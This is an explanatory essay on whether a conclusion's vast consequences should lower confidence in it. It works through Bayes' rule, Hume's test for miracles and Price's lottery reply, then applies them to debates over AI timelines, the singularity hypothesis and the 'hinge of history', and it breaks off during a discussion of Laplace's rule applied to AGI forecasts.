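# Should the enormity of a conclusion lower our confidence in it?

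## How the size of a conclusion could bear on belief in it

An enormous conclusion is a claim that would have vast consequences if true, whatever its probability. Examples are "this century will decide the whole human future" and "this gift could save trillions of lives". Writers on forecasting, philosophy and charity disagree about how the size of such a claim should affect confidence in it. Some treat size as a reason for doubt, others regard that doubt as a bias, and a third group holds that size should change what people do but not what they believe.

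Much of the current dispute is about artificial intelligence. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, a staff member of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tells family and friends about working on scenarios in which AI systems do practically everything humans can do, decades of scientific progress happen in months or years, and humanity may not stay in control. The writer calls these possibilities "completely wild" but takes them seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a scholarly case that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

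Suppose a careful friend argues, while admitting the uncertainties, that the coming decades may well determine how everything after them goes. A common reply is that this is too big to be true, though the person who says so often cannot point to a bad step in the argument. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this a very reasonable first reaction and admits he had it himself, but he goes on to reject it.

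Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when the essay appeared in 2021, also illustrates the careful friend's claim. He puts the chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) by 2100 at about two in three. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives about one in six, so the friend need not be close to certain. One in six is still startlingly high for an outcome of that size, and the reply disputes it.

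### What "too big" can mean

Someone who gives the reply may be objecting to the conclusion's vast consequences, its low probability before anyone argued for it, how strange it sounds, or the special role it gives the people who hear it. The friend's conclusion is open to all four objections, which makes them easy to confuse, but another conclusion could be open to only some of them.

One way a conclusion can be enormous is in its consequences, as with the conclusion that a large asteroid will hit the Earth some day. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) gives the chance of an impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs as about one in a hundred million in any given year. If that rate holds and nobody deflects the asteroid, the chance of at least one such impact in the next billion years is above 99.99%. The catastrophe is equally enormous over either period, but the probability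 is very different. The event is also not especially strange, and it gives nobody now alive a special part to play.

Smaller impacts show that the feeling that an event is "too big" to happen can be a poor guide to its probability. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and found that three struck the planet. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real objects of about 140 metres or more, that gives roughly nine impacts per 100,000 years, or about a 0.6% chance within an average human lifetime. They found that such an impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. Because the estimate rests on only three hits, one more or one fewer would have changed it by a third, but it is in line with earlier estimates.

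Improbable events that don't matter are even easier to find. A bridge player is dealt thirteen cards from a pack of 52, and Schultz, in *Understanding the Math Behind Bridge*, counts 635,013,559,600 possible hands. Each hand has less than one chance in 600 billion of being dealt, and usually nothing important follows from it. The mathematician John Allen Paulos, quoted in Novel Investor's *Innumeracy by John Allen Paulos*, remarks that it would be absurd for the player to work out those odds and conclude that the hand must be a different one.

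A conclusion can be strange and still be as well established as anything in physics. One example is that a person's head ages faster than their feet. Physicists at NIST, the US standards institute, raised one atomic clock about a foot above another and found that the higher one ran slightly faster, as general relativity predicts. Over a 79-year life, the difference across a foot of height adds up to about 90 billionths of a second. NIST's *Einstein’s General Relativity and Your Age* (2022) describes a later experiment that detected the effect across one millimetre.

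Finally, having a special role can be quite ordinary. Suppose five committee members are voting on the colour of a garden shed. If four of them vote independently and are each equally likely to choose green or brown, they split evenly three times in eight, and the fifth member then decides the colour. Somebody has to hold a pivotal position now and then, which is partly why Karnofsky distrusts any habit of thought that would reliably lead people living in the most important century to deny that they are.

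Strangeness and improbability are especially easy to confuse because the word "absurd" covers both. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes an absurdity heuristic by which people reject claims that break the surface pattern of what they are used to. One reader replied that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below, say, one in a hundred. That reader thought a lack of surface plausibility was some evidence against a claim, but never enough by itself to justify so low a probability for a forecast about the distant future. Size is also distinct from strangeness. The pseudonymous XiXiDu, in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, argues for discounting some far-reaching conclusions because of how much damage they could do if wrong, regardless of how weird they sound.

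### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

To judge whether the size of a conclusion should lower our confidence in it, we need a way to measure confidence and a rule for changing it. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is a person's credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account.

Karnofsky suspects that people who call a claim "too wild" are usually relying on a prior they haven't spelled out. They have some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. For example, a founder may have an excellent case for becoming the next Google, but almost no startup ends up anything like Google. Startups are the reference class, a group of similar cases, and the fraction that succeed on that scale is the base rate. Once the objection is stated this way, the founder can answer it by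 showing what sets this startup apart from the rest.

Bayes' rule determines how far such an answer should move the listener. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore odds of 1 to 999. The strength of the evidence is its Bayes factor: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) gives the rule as

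posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where "posterior" means after the evidence.

If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the evidence for it has a Bayes factor of 50, the odds go from 1:999 to 50:999. The new probability is 50 / (50 + 999), or about 4.8%, so the claim is still probably false even though the evidence is good. Counting cases gives the same answer. If one claim in a group of 1,000 is true, and a kind of evidence turns up for every true claim and for one false claim in fifty, it will turn up for the true claim and for about twenty false ones. About one in 21 of the claims with this evidence is therefore true.

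Doctors often meet this pattern. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, Marfan's syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common in people who have it as in people who don't, and a sign at the wrist is nine times as common. For a patient with both, the combined Bayes factor is 90, but the probability of having the disease is still only about 0.6%. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the signs are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the signs tend to occur together, the second adds less evidence than it appears to.

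The table gives the posterior probability for a few priors and Bayes factors.

| Bayes factor | Prior 1 in 10 | Prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 85% | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can thus reach very different conclusions because they began with different priors. The same calculation applies to Karnofsky's own numbers. One line of reasoning in the essay gives a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 that any given century is the decisive one for launching a galaxy-wide civilisation, while Karnofsky's credence that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, is 15 to 30%. Moving from the first figure to the second requires a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. A sceptic can deny that anyone has evidence that strong or, separately, argue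 that 1 in 1,000 was too high a prior.

### Evidence in bits

Multiplying large odds is clumsy, so people who work with Bayes' rule often take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form mainly because it gives a better feel for the strength of evidence. The usual unit is the bit. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024 and twenty bits by 1,048,576. In the worked example, the prior was about 10 bits below even odds and the evidence supplied 5.6 bits, which left the claim a little over 4 bits below even odds.

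Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that anyone can overcome twenty bits of improbability in about a minute by tossing a coin twenty times and writing down the result. The exact sequence had a chance of less than one in a million beforehand, yet the person who wrote it down is right to believe in it. The bridge player overcomes about 39 bits by looking at the cards. A low prior is therefore no barrier to belief if the evidence is strong enough, and seeing a hand of cards is overwhelming evidence about which hand it is. Nobody can observe the coming decades directly, and the evidence about them consists of trends, analogies and arguments whose Bayes factors are disputed.

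### Expected value

A credence alone does not settle what to do. The standard tool for deciding is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Researchers have done this calculation for asteroids. As Boslough recounts, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in 1994 that impacts kill a few thousand people a year on average, although there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of that average comes from rare events with very large death tolls. If an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has a yearly chance of one in a hundred million and would kill everyone on Earth, some eight billion people, it alone contributes about 80 expected deaths a year.

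Since then, surveys of the sky may have lowered the estimate to about 100 deaths a year, because they reduced the assessed probability of a catastrophic impact without changing how severe one would be. Newer simulations push the estimate back up, because they suggest that smaller asteroids than researchers had supposed could cause a global disaster.

Calculating expected value also involves the stakes, meaning how much better or worse things go depending on whether the claim is true and what people do about it. An enormous claim can have small stakes for a decision if nothing anyone does would make a difference. When the possible benefit is large enough, the calculation can seem to require acting on a tiny probability, a problem Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging.

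### Where size could come in

Neither Bayes' rule nor the definition of expected value makes a claim less probable just because it is large, but its size could still matter in several ways.

The size of a conclusion could lower its prior probability, if claims of vast consequence turn out to be true less often than modest ones. People often interpret the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which goes back through Carl Sagan to David Hume, in this way. Size could also be a reason to distrust the argument, if arguments for enormous conclusions are more likely to contain a mistake that nobody has found. A commenter on XiXiDu's essay compares this distrust to rejecting a design for a perpetual motion machine without being able to say which part fails.

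Size could also matter through people's motives, since a vast claim gives some people a reason to promote it and others a reason to dismiss it. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) dismisses predictions of human extinction on the grounds that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something", then promises "the most magical age in human history", which is also an enormous conclusion. Or size could affect only the decision, changing how much caution or effort people apply but not how strongly they believe the conclusion.

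Someone who doubts a claim for more than one of these reasons risks double counting. Karnofsky notes that many people throughout history have thought their own cause hugely important, and that most of them must have been wrong. A low prior based on that record already allows for the bad arguments and self-interest that led those people astray. Lowering confidence in the friend's claim again because such arguments tend to be bad, or because such people tend to have self-interested motives, would count those factors twice.

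## The view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

People who find a conclusion too big to believe often appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized that wording in *Broca's Brain* (1979), while discussing levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never said what "extraordinary" meant. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had asked for "extraordinary proof" in a 1975 letter, later defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, which doesn't help much because people expect different things.

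In Bayesian terms, the maxim means that a claim with a low prior needs a large Bayes factor. A few fairly reliable observers can provide one, as long as they don't share a source of error. Take a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and observers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 99 times in 100. If one observer confirms the claim, its probability rises to about 1%. A second independent confirmation raises it to about 50%, and a third to 99%.

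### Hume's test

The idea is much older than Sagan, and its most influential version is David Hume's essay on miracles. Hume thought of the argument in the 1730s at a Jesuit college in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle in the Jesuits' convent. According to Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Hume left the essay out of his first book for fear of giving offence and published a version only in 1748.

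When somebody reports seeing a dead man come back to life, Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, weighs the chance that this really happened against the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken. His rule is to "always reject the greater miracle", so he will believe the report only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. As an inequality, the test is

P(event) > P(testimony is false).

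The left side is the probability of the event before anyone reported it, and the right side is how often testimony of that quality is wrong.

This threshold is exactly right for a yes-or-no question. Let p be the prior probability of the event and e the chance that the witness gives the wrong answer, whatever the truth is. A true report of the event then has probability p(1 − e) and a false report has probability (1 − p)e, so the true report is more likely exactly when p > e. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, credits Hume with implicitly identifying the common mistake of ignoring the base rate, which a patient would make by treating signs of Marfan's syndrome as proof of having it.

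Hume thought that even enormous events could be proved. In a passage that Earman reprints, Hume imagines that writers in every language agree that the whole earth went dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers still find the same tradition everywhere. He says philosophers ought then to accept the darkness as certain and look for its cause.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who had edited Thomas Bayes's paper on probability after Bayes died, published a reply to Hume in 1767. Price observed that people routinely accept very improbable reports, such as the result of a lottery.

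Readers who followed Hume's test would reject every lottery result in a newspaper that gets 99% of them right. If the paper announces that ticket 4,207 has won a lottery of 10,000 tickets, the ticket's 1 in 10,000 chance of winning is lower than the paper's 1 in 100 chance of error, so under the test its owner should not believe the report. The same reasoning applies to any other number the paper might have printed. In the text that Earman reprints, Price makes this point with a less accurate newspaper, which is right two times in three and carries nine uncommon stories, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Readers who applied the test would reject all nine, although at that rate about six would be true.

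Hume's inequality fails here because it includes all of the paper's errors, not only those that name this ticket. In a million such draws, ticket 4,207 wins about 100 times, and the paper reports about 99 of those wins correctly. The paper also makes about 10,000 errors, but they are spread evenly across all the tickets, so only about one names ticket 4,207. Of every 100 reports that this ticket has won, 99 are true, so the owner should be 99% confident in the report. The Bayes factor is almost a million because the paper would so rarely print this number by mistake.

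A witness might err just as often as the paper, but always in favour of their own ticket. If that ticket is number 4,207, a million draws produce the same 99 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. The credence falls to about 1%, although neither the event nor the overall error rate has changed. The table also gives two cases in between.

| Share of errors that name ticket 4,207 | True reports per million draws | False reports per million draws | Credence in the report |
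| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| All | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

Millican therefore revises Hume's test so that the prior probability of an event must exceed the probability of a false report of that particular event. The chance that the newspaper would falsely report ticket 4,207 as the winner is about one in a million, well below the prior probability of 1 in 10,000. For the self-interested witness, the chance of a false report is about 1 in 100, which is far too high to pass the test.

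Even honest errors can all produce the same false claim. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in an 1814 essay that Earman also reprints, considers a witness who is wrong one time in ten. If this witness names the number drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the probability that the report is true is 9/10. If the witness has a stake in that number and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace then puts 999 black balls and one white ball in the urn. If a witness with nothing to gain reports a white ball, the probability that the report is true is only 9/1,008, less than 1%. A witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white, so every error produces the same improbable claim.

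Price wrongly held that a witness who is right nine times in ten gives odds of nine to one to any event, even the draw of the only black ball in a heap of 100. Laplace's method, which takes into account how unlikely that draw was to begin with, gives it a probability of 1 in 12. Price was more convincing about motives. He noted that if a group had bet on a lottery number, they would doubt a man who knew of the bet and told them the number had come up, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

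Improbability therefore counts heavily against a claim when error would tend to produce that very claim. Whether an enormous conclusion about the future is more like the ticket or the white ball depends on how such arguments go wrong. A dramatic prediction is especially suspect if forecasters' mistakes usually lead to dramatic predictions, or if other people repeat only the dramatic ones, but not if mistaken forecasters reach many different conclusions, most of them dull. Hume thought miracle reports were suspect in this way, and later in his essay he points to people's love of surprise and wonder and to the temptation to lie for a holy cause. Millican finds this part of the case strong, but the repaired test cannot justify dismissing all such reports without looking at the details.

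### What "extraordinary" means

Every lottery number is equally unlikely to be drawn, but nobody would call a draw of 4,207 extraordinary. As Deming recounts, Laplace called an event extraordinary only if it belonged to a class with very few members, such as drawing the one black ball from a million. Events that are rare in this sense have a low prior probability, which supports the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

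A claim can also be extraordinary because it contradicts what people have good reason to believe. The philosopher Russell Blackford, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of reincarnation. If it were real, scientists would have to revise much of their picture of the world, so all the evidence for that picture is evidence against reincarnation. Blackford doesn't treat the question as closed, but he would want exceptionally powerful evidence. He puts Holocaust denial in the same category. The murder of almost six million Jews was a vast event, but it is an established finding, so the extraordinary claim is that it didn't happen.

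Deming adopts a stricter version, in which a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence supports its exact opposite. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he reasons, it would take a million and one observations to establish that lead can float in the air. Novelty alone does not make a claim extraordinary, so the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly never was, because the stones people had watched fall had no wings or engines. Price had made a similar complaint about a king of Siam who refused to believe that water freezes in Europe, since experience of a hot country is a poor guide to what happens in a cold one.

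This is a useful check on lazy appeals to the maxim, but Deming takes it too far. He holds that if just one condition of an experiment has changed, earlier failures no longer count against the new result. By that rule, the inventor of a perpetual motion machine could dismiss all earlier failures by adding a new gear. Counting observations is also a poor way to measure evidence. In the lottery example, one report from a decent newspaper was enough to overcome odds of 9,999 to 1.

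How much a claim matters is separate from whether it describes something rare or conflicts with established findings. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* explicitly states that important or extreme consequences don't make a claim extraordinary, and Weinberg, in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, holds that a claim's usefulness need not change the strength of evidence required. In practice, people confuse these things. Deming describes how, in 2007, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling, citing iridium and glass spherules in sediments of that age. Two critics called the hypothesis an "extraordinary claim" and warned that "spectacular stories" use up science's credibility. It is fair to be cautious about such a hypothesis because large impacts are rare, but not because it is spectacular.

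Consequences can still matter indirectly, by giving people a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. In the IEET essay, Blackford advises suspicion of atrocity stories that political leaders use to justify a war. Such stories are easy to invent and hard to investigate, and people readily believe them of an enemy. He extends the point to the claim that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. As with the witness with the lottery ticket, the motive makes the testimony weaker evidence but doesn't make the event less likely.

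### When making the claim is evidence

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson argued that an extraordinary claim usually *is* extraordinary evidence, because people seldom make such claims without good reason to think them true. Before 11 September 2001, almost nobody expected two airliners to hit the World Trade Center on the same morning, but one news agency report was enough to justify believing that they had, because news agencies hardly ever make up such a thing. Hanson thinks the demand for extraordinary evidence should apply to subjects on which people too easily claim more than their evidence supports.

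Yudkowsky disagreed, and thought a very low prior could be enough to make the maxim apply. Fewer people will make up a stranger claim, so hearing it is stronger evidence, but the prior may shrink by a larger factor than the evidence grows. Suppose one person in a million would make a claim if it were false, everyone would make it if it were true, and its prior is one in a billion. After hearing the claim, a listener should give it a probability of only about one in a thousand.

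Hanson's argument also works best for a listener who hears from one particular person. In a world of eight billion people, about 8,000 would tell a falsehood that one person in a million would tell, and a listener who looks for them will find some. Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics* quotes a writer who considered more than 100,000 reported UFO sightings, about 5% of them hard to explain. The writer gave substantial weight to the possibility that amazing devices or organisms from secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, were responsible. To draw that conclusion, one would first need to know how many puzzling reports to expect if every sighting had an ordinary cause. With so many sightings, the number could be in the thousands.

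Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* (2007) expresses his disagreement with Yudkowsky mathematically. Someone who reasons imperfectly predicts the size of the next disaster from noisy information. The predictor benefits from accuracy but also from attention, which increases with the size of the predicted disaster. Disaster sizes follow a power law, so larger disasters are rarer. In this model, a listener should scale the prediction down, partly because the predictor exaggerates for attention and partly because small disasters are more common, which makes an honest mistake more likely to be an overestimate.

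Surprisingly, the size of this correction doesn't depend on how unlikely the predicted disaster is. Hanson measures disasters on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting a fixed amount means dividing the predicted severity by a fixed number. If that number is ten, the listener's best guess should be one million deaths after a warning of ten million, and 100 million after a warning of a billion. This result depends on convenient assumptions, including that attention rises in step with the logarithm of severity, and Hanson accepted that other models might give different answers. He also thought that attention-seeking was the bigger problem in practice, but said he had not shown it.

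### The singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad has applied the maxim to one of the largest claims about AI, the singularity hypothesis. It holds that AI agents will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he stresses how much growth this involves. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

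Thorstad calls these growth claims extraordinary, and explains in a footnote that he means they have a low prior probability. He argues that their advocates must therefore give "many excellent reasons" to think that AI will grow this way. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. Until advocates meet this burden, he thinks low credence in the hypothesis is appropriate "because of the extraordinary nature of its growth claims". He does not say that a singularity is impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. In 2024 he judged that the leading philosophical defences, by Bostrom and David Chalmers, had not met the burden.

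Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean improbable, so the maxim cannot itself show that the hypothesis is improbable. He gives two separate reasons for the low prior. The first is that rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model of the world's population implied that it would become infinite by 2026, whereas a 2019 United Nations projection has it flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100. The second is that research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put in vastly more labour and money. A critic could choose a different reference class, such as the long-run record of world economic growth. Some estimates show that growth speeding up over the centuries, which would make further acceleration less surprising.

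The amount of evidence Thorstad asks for depends on how fast and for how long intelligence would have to grow, not on how much would be at stake. He separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he discusses why people fall back on weaker versions when challenged. Weaker versions need less evidence, but their conclusions can be almost as enormous. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of technological progress in a few years would transform the world without requiring intelligence to approach infinity in 18 months.

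## The view that few times and few people can matter most

MacAskill, who co-wrote that 2025 forecast, had earlier argued in detail against believing anything so dramatic about the present. Thorstad gets a low prior from the way rapid growth usually levels off, whereas MacAskill got one by counting people. Only a few people can be among the most influential who ever live, so if the future holds a vast number of people, anyone who seems to be one of those few should be surprised.

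MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, challenges the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that we live "during the hinge of history", a dangerous period after which humanity, if it acts wisely, could spread through the galaxy. He describes two ways Parfit could be right. On the Time of Perils view, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens make extinction unusually likely for a few centuries, until people become wiser or settle other planets. On the Value Lock-In view, a coming technology, most likely AI far more intelligent than humans, will let whoever controls it fix civilisation's values for good.

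### The chance of being among the most influential

MacAskill measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He chose this definition to help decide whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or save it. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy also grows sevenfold. Saving therefore looks better unless today's opportunities are exceptional. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all later history but had no way of knowing it had little influence.

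He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live. For the prior, he uses the self-sampling assumption, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this assumption, before people look at evidence about their own position, they should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever exists. If n people ever live, the chance of being among the m who have the most of some quality is m/n. For example, the chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

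The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars as densely, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior of being in the top million is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even with just 100 trillion people to come, it is 1 in 100 million. (The leverage penalty, a prior that falls in proportion to the number of people one could affect, is a close relative.)

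As the bridge hand showed, strong enough evidence can overcome any prior. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial whose result just reaches p = 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that striking one time in twenty. Under reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3. Reaching 10 million would take fifteen independent trials, all with that result.

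MacAskill thought the arguments for the two views were informal, rested on little data and had received little close scrutiny from outside critics. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than one good trial, and certainly not three million times as much. In his 2019 online essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he had reached a similar result by a different argument. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge of history, then such evidence turns up in about 1% of ordinary centuries, and its Bayes factor is at most 100. He considered 1% conservative, given how the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the two world wars might have looked to people at the time. He also suspected that anyone who concluded that they lived at the hinge of history had probably reasoned badly.

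### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill changed the hypothesis. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version, Mogensen points out, already assumes that there will be a vast number of future people. If we knew it to be true, we would know that humanity was going to last a very long time, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. But Parfit thought preventing extinction was most urgent at the hinge of history.

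Mogensen considers a repair, which is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. A person can accept that and still think extinction may come soon. But after the repair, the tiny prior no longer follows. Let N be the number of people, counted in millions, so that the chance of being in the top million is 1/N. When N is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption requires averaging that chance over the possible values:

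P(top million) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N).

When the population size N is uncertain, a person's chance of ranking first is the expected value of 1/N, which can be much higher than one over the expected population, 1/E(N). Suppose a club will end up with either 10 members or 1,000, with equal probability. A member's chance of being the tallest is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000, or about 5%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the club stays small. The expected size of the club is 505, and one over that is only about 0.2%.

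Mogensen applies this to a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last generation. N is then 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. The other 90% can only add to it. The result is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The Bayes factor needed to reach a credence of 1 in 10 falls from around 100,000 trillion to about 8,600.

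That is still far more than the factor of 100 that MacAskill cites as the usual threshold for decisive evidence. Nearly all of the new prior also comes from futures in which humanity ends with us, where one person in 7,700 is in the top million. So the correction doesn't make it likely that we hold a special place in a long history.

MacAskill had dealt with the same problem before Mogensen's paper. His 2019 essay originally gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected one million centuries, and made the 1/E(N) mistake of setting the prior for this century at one in a million. In March 2020 he added a correction: the prior is 1/n conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries. He then discussed the joint claim that this is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. He argued that both the Time of Perils and the Value Lock-In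 views imply that this joint claim is probably true if people act wisely.

E(1/N) is the right prior for the claim Mogensen discusses, but it does not support the joint claim. It is harder to say which claim matters. People who had a real chance to prevent extinction but failed would be hugely influential on MacAskill's own definition, because influence depends on the good they could have expected to do. But they would not satisfy his hypothesis, which requires them to be among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, because that many people would never have existed. That is a good reason to side with Mogensen about the hypothesis. Parfit's defenders still need to argue that, if humanity survives and fills the galaxy, the people who mattered most would be us rather than some of the trillions who came later.

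Comparing ourselves with people in the past adds little. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so by the same reasoning the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that nobody can send money to the past, so a donor need only compare the present with the future. And MacAskill himself believes that we are more influential than everyone before us.

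### Whether influence keeps growing

That belief is the basis of MacAskill's second argument, which is meant to work whatever the prior. He compares us with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, thought slavery was natural, and could not have known how long the future might be. That person would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. The same is true to a lesser degree of people in 1920 and 1970, since scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Influence has risen mainly because knowledge, including moral knowledge, has risen. Knowledge should keep rising, so the people we could leave our money to will probably have even more influence than we do.

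Mogensen objects that MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in, say, 1200, so the claim that influence has risen over time rests mostly on how we compare with everyone earlier. Mogensen also finds it odd on its face that later people would have more influence, since the past affects the future and not the reverse. In his view, the idea makes sense only because MacAskill leaves out what people achieve by investing, yet MacAskill never clearly distinguishes investing from direct spending. MacAskill classes time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to treat shaping a society's values as direct spending.

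The most damaging objection is that deciding whether to give now or later requires comparing direct spending with investing at each date, and MacAskill tracks only one of them. Suppose that a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, and that a unit invested also did 1 then and does 10 now. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen tenfold, but a donor today has no reason to prefer saving. MacAskill's point that our successors will know more than we do is still a reason to wait, provided that we have successors.

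### Counting centuries when history is young

Karnofsky counts centuries instead of people. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on the definition, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the prior that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior drops below 1 in 10 million. He says this argument comes close to his own biggest reason for hesitating in the past.

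He answers that if humanity lasts billions of years, we would be among the very earliest humans. (He argues elsewhere that every view of humanity's long-run future is wild in some way.) Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and it already builds computers and explores the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that one begins in the next 100. Either assumption gives his figure of about 1 in 1,000 per century. Being early thus raises the prior of 1 in 10 million by a factor of 10,000, before he considers AI. His own credence is still roughly 100 times higher.

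MacAskill grants much of this. He thinks the best argument that we live at the hinge of history is that the economy is growing unusually fast and cannot do so for long. If it grew at just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He says that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should be at least 10% confident that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives this century a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as Karnofsky's figure.

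This concession is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's earlier comparison. He lets an argument about growth rates outweigh an enormous improbability, and that argument is informal too. So he cannot give the arguments about AI only the weight of one modest trial simply because they are informal. His better reply is that being early and growing fast single out an era of several thousand years, but give no reason to favor this century over the next few. Closing the remaining hundredfold gap requires evidence about this century in particular.

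### Semi-informative priors

Karnofsky looked for some of that evidence in work by Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given date.

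Laplace's rule for events that have never happened amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that after n failures the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, with each year as one attempt, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten.

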